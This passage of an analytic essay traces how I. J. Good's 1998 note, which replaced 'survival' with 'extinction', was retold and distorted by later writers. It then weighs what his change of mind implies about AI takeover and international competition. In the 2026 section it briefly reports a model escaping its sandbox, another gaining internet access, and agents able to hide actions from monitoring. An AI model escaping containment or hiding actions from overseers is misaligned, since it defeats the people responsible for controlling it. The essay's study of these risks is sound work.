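Calling the note a "message in a bottle" also changes its audience. A message in a bottle is for whoever finds it, but Good was answering a request from the people giving him an award. The image implies that the note was waiting for Barrat, who says in the next two sentences that he and Good now have something important in common. At this point in the retelling, Good moves from Kurzweil's side to Barrat's.

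Barrat adds that Good, "as his life wound down", had revised more than his belief in the probability of God's existence. This suggests that Good had revised a probability of extinction and that he did so near death, but he gave no such probability in the note and lived for more than ten years after writing it. Later writers took both suggestions further.

The website io9 published the chapter on 2 October 2013, the day after the book came out. The headline, *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, adapts Good's line about the last invention that people "need" ever make. Good meant that people could stop inventing because machines would do it for them. The headline leaves out "need", which suggests that people may not be around to invent anything else. The book's title, *Our Final Invention*, can be read either way.

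The note appears in the last few paragraphs of a piece that io9 estimated would take eighteen minutes to read. Anyone who stopped halfway would have read about Good's optimism under a frightening headline, but would not have learned that he later changed his mind.

### A review without Good

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, reviewed the book in a Scientific American guest post titled *Our Final Invention* on 11 October 2013. He mentioned neither Good nor the note. He disclosed that he was a friendly reader. He knew Barrat, who had sent him a free advance copy in the hope of a review, and the book cited his research. He was also an unpaid adviser to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the book discusses at length.

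Baum welcomed the book as a counterpoint to Kurzweil, whose tone he found "dangerously optimistic", and he thought its portrait of the people behind AI was the best thing about it. The note would have suited both of these main points, because Good's change of mind is a story about a person moving away from Kurzweil's position.

Barrat discusses at length the economic and military pressures that push AI forward. Baum thought that people could harness these pressures, since it is in nobody's interest for humanity to be destroyed. Good had written that international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. Baum could also have used Good as an example of a pessimist on this question and argued against him.

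When Baum asked whom readers should believe, he turned to living researchers rather than Good. He cited his own 2009 study of people working on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is capable across a broad range of tasks, which had found them divided on what would happen and when. His main complaint was that Barrat spent only about half a chapter on solutions, and Good's gloomy remark offered none. Baum probably left out the note only because he cared more about the argument than its history. Still, a sympathetic early reader could recommend the book without mentioning the note.

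### Wikipedia and its footnotes

Wikipedia's biography of Good covers this in one sentence, which cites Pendleton for the claim that Good "suspected" in 1998 that an ultraintelligent machine "would lead to the extinction of man". The editors call the text in which he said this an "unpublished autobiographical statement". They keep Good's hedge but omit the award, the Cold War, international competition and the lemmings.

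Wikipedia's sentence also changes the apparent source of the words. Barrat quotes a page that Pendleton gave him, not her account of what Good wrote. Someone who reads only Wikipedia's sentence would think the wording depends on an assistant's memory, and might reasonably trust it less than a document.

In Barrat's chapter, Pendleton first tells Barrat that Good changed his mind and only later finds the biography. An editor could easily have made the slip by confusing the two events.

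The editors supplied the phrase "would lead to." Good only proposed changing a word in a sentence, and they presented the natural reading of the altered sentence as what he wrote.

The footnote is much better than the sentence above, and readers who open it can use it to correct that sentence. It quotes all five sentences of the note, along with Barrat's introduction, and cites his book, though without a page number. It also keeps his bracketed words and ellipsis where he put them, so its writer almost certainly copied his text.

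But readers could also miscount the evidence, because the biography cites Barrat's chapter again a little further on, under its io9 headline, for the story of Good's friendship with Pendleton. The book and the web article look like two sources in the list of references, but they are the same chapter.

Directly before the sentence, the editors describe a $600 million computer that Graphcore, the hardware company whose post on Good appeared in 2016, proposed to name in his honour, and say the company hoped to take a first step towards his ultraintelligent machine. The placement is odd, because readers learn of a plan to honour Good by starting to build the machine just before they learn that he came to suspect it would end the human race.

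Old copies of the biography help to date the sentence about Pendleton. JewAge's *I. J. Good* reproduces an undated earlier version in which the text goes straight from Good's election to the film academy in 1995 to his sense of humour. The sentence now comes between the two. An editor had added it by September 2024, when Knowledge (XXG), a mirror site that scrambles Wikipedia's text, stored a copy that includes its beginning.

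A mailing-list post suggests that the sentence is older still. In November 2023, Barton W. (2023) wrote on a list hosted by the software site SourceForge that Good had "reportedly" written in an "unpublished autobiography" that the machine "would lead to the extinction of humans". This wording is very close to Wikipedia's, and Barrat does not describe the note in those terms. Two people could have arrived at the wording separately, but Barton W. had more likely read Good's Wikipedia biography, in which case the sentence was there by 25 November 2023.

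Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future, uses the note to support a different claim. The July 2018 version, which A Medley of Potpourri (2018) reposted, listed Good with Turing and the computer scientist Marvin Minsky as scholars whose "occasional statements" expressed concern that a superintelligence could seize control, but "contained no call to action". The current version makes much the same claim about Good and Minsky, and again cites Barrat's passage for Good.

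This retelling keeps the takeover and leaves out the extinction, while the biography does the opposite. Keeping the takeover is arguably the more careful choice, because Good was surer of it than of extinction. But one passage can't show that he expressed the concern "occasionally", even if his other writings do.

The claim that Good made no call to action is false if it covers his whole career. In 1970 he had proposed an association to deal with the dangers of the ultraintelligent machine, and Luke Muehlhauser's timeline had quoted the proposal online since 2012. The five sentences from 1998 contain no such call, so anyone who knew Good's worries only from that note would naturally get this wrong.

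### Losing the author and the hedge

In spring 2017 a course page at Roanoke College in Virginia included two fragments of the note in a list of quotations and credited both to Barrat. One is the sentence about international competition, with "[Good]" replacing "He". The other is "'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'".

Good's choice of the third person probably caused the mistake. "He thinks" sounds like a biographer describing somebody else, and whoever compiled the list may not have realised that Good was writing about himself. Students could see that the opinion in the sentence about competition was Good's, but the other fragment has no subject, so the proposal to change the word looks like Barrat's own.

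The same compiler credited the 1965 sentence about survival to Good, naming both his paper and Barrat's book. The page therefore presents Good as the optimist and Barrat as his corrector. The fragment about the change also leaves out the preceding words, "he now suspects that", which makes his suspicion read as an instruction.

The compiler also credited Barrat with a comment by Vinge, who wrote that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but did not pursue its most disturbing consequences. The compiler did credit Vinge with a passage from *The Coming Technological Singularity*, in which he argues that progress would continue even if every government feared the technology, because any country that banned it would merely ensure that somebody else got it. He mentions military, economic and even artistic advantages. Good later made the same argument in half a sentence, but the page's readers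 had no way of knowing that both men had made it.

In the mailing-list version, Barton W. replaced Good's "suspects" with "reportedly." Good's word describes how strongly he believed that the machine would bring extinction, whereas "reportedly" describes how sure Barton W. was that Good had written any such thing. Even if the note is genuine, its main claim is still a suspicion. Barton W.'s wording makes Good sound sure about extinction and leaves only the existence of his statement in doubt.

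Still, Barton W. was open about what he didn't know, and he gave readers two leads for checking the story. He said Barrat's book "possibly" had an excerpt from the unpublished work, and he linked to a scan of the 1965 paper for Good's early opinions.

The most elaborate retelling is *I. J. Good*, a 2026 entry in You On AI Field Guide, a website with more than 8,500 entries. Its unnamed writer also uses "reportedly" and gives no source. The writer says Good "reportedly wanted to replace" the word, which is a stronger claim than saying he suspected it should be replaced. Unlike Wikipedia's editors, the writer kept international competition as Good's reason.

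The writer adds that Good spent "the rest of his long life revising his estimate" of whether humanity would survive. The record contains no such series of revisions, and Good did not estimate humanity's chances in any of his known remarks after 1965. Barrat had compared the change of mind with Good's revised probability for God. The guide's writer turns this comparison into an explanation, saying that Good was a Bayesian "updating his estimate of one probability" because the evidence that people could control the machine had come to look worse. Good may have reasoned like that, but he cited no new evidence in the five sentences.

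The guide calls Good's replacement of "survival" with "extinction" the "most honest completion" of his idea, rather than a rejection of it. This implies that the 1965 argument already led to extinction and that Good had stopped short of saying so. But his argument for an intelligence explosion supports neither outcome over the other, so he needed a further reason to expect extinction. He eventually gave competition between countries as that reason, which he had not used in 1965.

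The guide's writer says both of Good's positions are "contained in the original sentence". That fits the sentence about the last invention, which includes a condition about docility. But the word Good wanted to change is in the opening sentence, which has no such condition. Treating the two as one sentence makes the note look like a judgment on whether people can meet the condition. Good came close to that judgment when he wrote that people could not prevent a takeover, but he did not present the new word as a comment on docility.

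The writer also calls the change of mind the most honest act of Good's intellectual life. That is high praise for something Good only "reportedly" did. According to Barrat, nobody read out the biography in which he did it, so it was a poor way to correct the public record, if that was Good's aim.

### Accounts that stop at 1965

A passage on Bookmate, apparently from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), introduces Good as the chief statistician in Turing's codebreaking team. Bostrom thinks Good might have been the first to set out the essentials of the intelligence explosion, and quotes the 1965 paper from the definition onwards, including the proviso that the machine be docile. The passage includes neither the sentence about survival nor the note.

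The two omissions are connected. Good's 1998 note changed a word in his opening sentence, so a writer who starts quoting at the definition has no reason to mention the correction. A writer who wants a warning from Good can instead use the docility proviso, which anyone can look up. Bostrom's book appeared only a year after Barrat's, so he may have written the passage before he could have known about the note.

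Critics of AI forecasts cite the 1965 paper as a failed prediction. In SuperintelligenceRecord's *I. J. Good*, part of a list of failed predictions, the anonymous compiler gives his forecast an arrival date of 2000 and an interval of thirty-five years. The compiler marks it "closed" because the twentieth century ended without a machine that matched general human intelligence. The quotation includes Good's prediction that somebody would build the machine but stops before his claim that it would be the last invention people needed.

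The compiler does not mention Good's later fear in the context or the explanation. The forecast was wrong whatever Good thought of the consequences, but without that fear the list portrays him as a man who was too excited about machines. The AI guide starts from the same paper and portrays him as someone who saw the danger earlier than almost anyone.

Barrat has also told Good's story without the note. Barrat (2025), *The intelligence explosion*, uses Good's phrase as the book's title and in the titles of three chapters, the first of them subtitled "lighting the fuse". Kirkus Reviews' *The Intelligence Explosion* dates the book to 16 September 2025 and describes it as evoking an urgent threat driven by "fierce competition". Barrat introduced the book through five main points in Next Big Idea Club's *The Intelligence Explosion*, where he credited Good with the idea but did not mention that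 Good had come to fear it.

On the dangers, Barrat quoted Arthur C. Clarke rather than Good. Clarke had told him in an interview that people steer the future because they are the most intelligent creatures, and that anything more intelligent would steer it in their place. Barrat then gave Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Good's sentence about the machines taking over would have fitted there just as well. Five short points leave little room, and Barrat may well retell the story of Good's change of mind in the book, but he didn't choose it as one of the things a new reader most needed to know.

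The summary also simplifies the origin of the idea. Barrat writes that Good drew on his wartime experience to realise that a machine as smart as a human might soon make itself smarter. In 2013 he had written, more carefully, that no straight line connected Bletchley Park with the intelligence explosion. In the summary, he also mentions that companies and governments are racing to build general AI, but doesn't connect this race with the competition that Good had blamed in 1998.

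### The versions compared

| Date | Source | Wording | Stated evidence | Change from Barrat's 2013 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | Barrat | Good "now suspects" that "extinction" should replace "survival" | A biography by Good, which Pendleton supplied | None; this is the text that later writers used |
| October 2013 | Scientific American | No mention of Good | None | Leaves out the whole story |
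| Spring 2017 | Roanoke College | "'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'" | Barrat's book | Drops "suspects" and credits the words to Barrat |
| July 2018 | Wikipedia on existential risk, in the copy by A Medley of Potpourri | Good was concerned that a superintelligence "could seize control" | A footnote; the current one quotes Barrat | Drops extinction and adds that there was no call to action |
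| 2023 | New Statesman | Good "radically altered his stance" | A quotation from the note | Strengthens the summary and drops the Cold War |
| November 2023 | Barton W. | The machine "would lead to the extinction of humans" | "Reportedly"; possibly Barrat's book | Drops "suspects" and the reason |
| By September 2024 | Wikipedia's biography of Good, in the copy by Knowledge (XXG) | In the current version, Good "suspected" that the machine would lead to extinction | Pendleton in the text, Barrat's book in the current footnote | Attributes the report to Pendleton and drops the reason |
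| 2025 | Next Big Idea Club | Good first put forward the intelligence explosion | None | Barrat leaves out the change of mind |
| 2026 | You On AI Field Guide | "Extinction" was the "most honest completion" of Good's idea | "Reportedly", without a source | Keeps competition, drops "suspects" and adds a lifelong revision |

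## What can the change of mind be used to argue?

Good's change of mind justifies examining his argument from international competition, but does little to support the argument's conclusion. Writers who cite the change usually want to use it for more, such as to lend their view an expert's authority or to present a prophecy that recent events have confirmed. Sceptics reply that Good had been wrong about these machines before.

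### The man who thought of it

The simplest argument is that the man who proposed the intelligence explosion came to fear it. Good had been thinking about intelligent machines since the Second World War, and he had no book to sell or laboratory to fund when he wrote the note. If someone like that came to suspect it would end badly, people who have thought about it less should at least worry.

But thinking of an idea doesn't make someone an authority on its consequences. Good's knowledge of computers and neural networks is relevant to whether machines could become clever enough to take over. Diplomats and historians of arms control are better placed to judge whether competing governments could stop them. Nobody is an expert on what would happen to people after machines took over, because it has never happened.

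Good was also not the only person to come up with the idea. lukeprog quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1949 described a critical size above which machines could build more complex machines in an "explosive" process. In a comment under the timeline, lukeprog says such a history can reduce "unwarranted hero worship", among other things.

A defender of the argument can reply that Good knew more about rivalry between states than most mathematicians. He spent eleven years at GCHQ after the war and later worked at two defence establishments. He had also seen his own government build Colossus and keep it secret for about thirty years. That secrecy is directly relevant to competition, because a treaty against building ultraintelligent machines would achieve little if a country could build one in secret.

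So his years in signals intelligence give his doubts some weight. However, he worked on ciphers and statistics rather than treaties, and he wouldn't discuss what he did at GCHQ, so nobody can check what it taught him about governments. Codebreakers also get a biased view of states, because they see more of what states hide from one another and less of the agreements states keep. Above all, Good had left GCHQ three years before he wrote cheerfully about American and Russian machines merging, so his experience in intelligence can't by itself explain why he was afraid in 1998.

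Employees of AI companies are now better placed than Good to testify about competition. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. That pressure is also a convenient excuse for a company that would rather not slow down. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means of controlling the pace, which suggests they did not think control was impossible.

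### A convert's testimony

People learn little when a lifelong pessimist is pessimistic again. Good's doubts are more informative because he had urged people to build the machine early, so he had to correct his own best-known line, which people don't usually enjoy doing.

A convert's fear might deserve more attention than a lifelong pessimist's, as some invented figures show. Suppose a lifelong pessimist has a 95 per cent chance of expressing fear if the danger is great and a 90 per cent chance if it is small. His expressing fear adds about a quarter of a deciban to the case for great danger. If the chances for a former optimist are 20 per cent and 5 per cent, his expressing fear adds about six decibans.

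Those six decibans depend on the assumption that an optimist is four times as likely to change his mind if the danger is great as if it is not. That is reasonable if he has learned something about the danger. If he is only tired or disappointed, he is equally likely to change his mind in either case, so his conversion is not evidence of danger.

A particular listener may learn little even from a well-founded change of mind. If a colleague takes an umbrella after checking a barometer you haven't seen, you learn something about the weather, but if you have seen it too, you learn only how she reads it. Other people can learn from an expert's change of mind only to the extent that it rests on evidence or reasoning they lack.

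Good gave his reason for changing his mind, but Cade had published much the same argument about rival nations in 1966. Readers who find it convincing should already have allowed for it, so they would be counting the same argument twice if they raised their estimate again because Good agreed.

People also choose which converts to quote. If there are a thousand optimists and a thousand pessimists, and 5 per cent of each group change sides for reasons unrelated to the truth, each side gains fifty converts whose stories it can quote.

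The best argument for giving Good's change of mind some weight is that he may have had reasons he didn't write down. People rarely set out a full case in a biography for an award, and a judgement formed over forty years can be better than the one-line argument given for it. But readers can't tell whether the change came from an unstated insight, low spirits or a liking for a striking phrase, so it deserves only a little weight.

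Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave a more informative account of changing his mind than Good, who offered almost no evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that over a few months he had become convinced that companies must improve their models more slowly. The first of his two concerns was how fast AI had advanced since about that summer. Other people can check that claim, and he has seen work inside his company that outsiders haven't. His motives are more open to suspicion than Good's because he runs one of the competing companies, but readers can allow for that when they weigh his evidence.

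### Did 2026 prove him right?

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was once it is known. It can make Good's remark about competition look like remarkable foresight, now that companies and governments compete openly over superintelligence. Other events would have made other remarks look prophetic. For example, in September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). An admirer could say that Good foresaw this in 1962, when he imagined a summit conference between American and Russian oracles, although he was describing talks between machines rather than governments.

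A fairer test is to ask what someone who accepted Good's claim would have expected beforehand. If competition makes a takeover impossible to prevent, competitors should find it very hard to hold back when doing so puts them at a disadvantage, and rival governments should fail to agree on restraints.

Some events in 2026 fit this argument. In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In September Amodei wrote that not building the technology might simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Anthropic argues in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* that democracies must lead in developing AI. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails 'super intelligence' while calls for caution at APEC summit*, President Trump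 told a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that his government opposed anything "to control or stifle SI", his term for superintelligence.

Yet companies did hold back. OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). It paused again in September, when a research model gained limited internet access. Training resumed after eleven days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On 12 September the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

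Anthropic then delayed the first stage of training its next model until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts a company at a competitive disadvantage.

Anthropic also plans to wait fourteen days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. This would slow the process Good described, in which each machine designs the next. With such a wait, each round of the chip-designing program in the earlier example would take at least two weeks, so growth could be fast without running away. But a competitor that didn't wait would soon be ahead, and Anthropic calls the measure an experiment.

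These delays are weak evidence against inevitability. A laboratory three months ahead of its rivals gives up only about an eighth of its lead by stopping for eleven days. OpenAI's pauses also followed breaches that it could hardly ignore. A company that stopped for a year while a rival overtook it would be much stronger evidence against Good.

Most of this evidence concerns competition between companies, whereas Good blamed competition between countries. OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, so a single law could bind them. Amodei wants such a law because one company that failed to comply could endanger the public, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He wants the law to set an initial waiting period of sixty to ninety days. But he considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not develop the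 technology first. Good's argument applies much better to this objection to a halt than to the rivalry between the two companies.

The talks between America and China are a more direct test. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two governments expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, he said Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

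If both governments keep to the military agreement, neither can gain an advantage by removing people from those decisions. That would block one way competition might lead to a takeover. But the agreement would achieve little if the person involved approved whatever the machine recommended. The incident channel helps mainly after something has gone wrong.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations now allow. He also says China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. Rivalry has so far limited the US and China to small agreements.

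Believing that nobody can stop the machines may also make them harder to stop. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". The earlier example of two countries shows how this could happen. Each gets 3 if both refrain from building, 4 if it alone builds, 2 if both build and 1 if only the other builds. Suppose that if one or both countries build, there is a 50 per cent risk that everyone dies, an outcome worth 0. Let *q* be the probability that the other country refrains. Refraining is then worth 3*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) and building is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so refraining is better when *q* is above one third. A government convinced by Good that the other side will build therefore has a reason to build too. His pessimism could help to bring about what he feared, even if his prediction was correct.

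In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that developers and governments can change the risk. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that things will go well if everyone does their job. He adds that Anthropic leads others to race by racing to superintelligence. This exchange doesn't refute Good's point about competition, but Amodei's case shows that the existence of a race isn't enough to support Good's claim that we "cannot" prevent machines from taking over.

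None of these events tests Good's suspicion about extinction. In October the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported a flaw that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The flaw is evidence that control is difficult, which bears on the docility proviso, but the agents didn't take over. Because nobody has yet built a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity, human survival up to 2026 is no evidence against his suspicion, and the race to build such machines doesn't confirm it.

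### The man who guessed 1978

Sceptics can start from Good's record. He guessed that the ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978, then thought it more probable than not that somebody would build it by the end of the century, and both dates passed without it. Sceptics can fairly ask why anyone should listen to him about what the machine would do, since past forecasts are among the most useful things to know about a forecaster.

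A single failure at roughly even odds shows little, however. If "more probable than not" meant 55 per cent, a forecaster with perfect judgement would still be wrong 45 per cent of the time. Someone so overconfident that such forecasts fail 90 per cent of the time would be wrong twice as often, so the missed deadline at the end of the century favours overconfidence by a factor of two, or three decibans. Good's guess of 1978 adds less than a second independent failure would, because he offered it only "for what it is worth" and any machine too late for 2000 was also too late for 1978.

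Good could have been wrong about when an ultraintelligent machine would be built and still be right about competition. The date depended partly on how hard the machine was to build and how much people would spend on it, while his claim about competition depends on whether rivals can trust one another.

A sceptic has two decent replies. First, Good put no date on his claim about competition, so it can't fail by missing a deadline, but that makes it less tested rather than more reliable. Second, the missed deadline has some bearing on competition. America and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals for decades after 1965 without racing to build an ultraintelligent machine, so rivalry alone doesn't produce such a race. Good could have answered, probably rightly, that neither country knew how to build one, but then his argument applies only once governments think the machine is within reach.

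Anyone who discounts Good's 1998 view because of the failed forecast should also discount his hopeful view of 1965. The argument from competition then has to persuade people without Good's authority, and Cade's version could do that equally well.

### Reading 1965 backwards

A reader who knows about the note can easily find a warning in the 1965 paper, which includes the proviso that the machine be docile and the remark about the human race becoming redundant. An author's later comment on his own sentence is usually a good guide to what he meant.

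Good commented in 1998 that the sentence needed a different word. If he had meant the 1965 paper as a warning, he would have had little to take back. Reading it as a warning removes the change of mind that suggested this reading. It also hides that he wanted people to build the machine early, and makes his mixed remarks over the next thirty-three years look like steady progress towards one conclusion.

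People can make this kind of mistake without the note. In 2012, the year before Barrat published the note, lukeprog introduced Good's lecture on the Perceptron as an account of a rapid route to "dangerous machine takeover". In the lines lukeprog then quotes, Good leaves open whether the result will be Utopia or extermination, so the description reflects what later writers feared more than what Good had concluded.

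A defender can rightly say that a text may contain a danger its author didn't take seriously enough. That is a good reason to study the proviso, but it isn't evidence of what Good believed in 1965. Without the note, the proviso supports the claim that he made the machine's benefits depend on people being able to control it, and that he didn't explain how they would do so. It doesn't show that he expected them to fail or wanted anyone to hold back. A writer who needs an early warning from Good can use the 1958 Perceptron lecture instead.

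### A sentence for careful writers

Someone who wants to mention the reversal accurately in one sentence could write:

In 1965, I. J. Good claimed that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In a biographical note that he reportedly supplied for a 1998 award, he wrote that he "now suspects" that "extinction" should replace "survival" in that claim. He thought that international competition made it impossible to prevent machines from taking over. James Barrat published part of the note in 2013.

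"Reportedly" applies only to the story of how Good came to supply the note, which seems to rest on Pendleton's memory, so it can't replace "suspects". Readers can see from Barrat's name where the wording comes from, and from "in part" that Good may have qualified it elsewhere in the biography.

"Wrote" is safer than "warned" because Good submitted the text for an award and, by Barrat's account, nobody read it aloud. The sentence includes the 1965 claim to show readers what he wanted to change. It omits the label "former optimist" because that would exaggerate how far he had moved.

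The semicolon matters too, since "because" would add a step from takeover to extinction that Good left out. "Thought" keeps the firmer verb he used for the takeover.

A writer can leave out the lemmings, which add colour but no further claim about machines. A very short version could say that Good, "by James Barrat's account, later suspected that the machine would bring extinction". This omits the award and the reason but keeps the source and the doubt.
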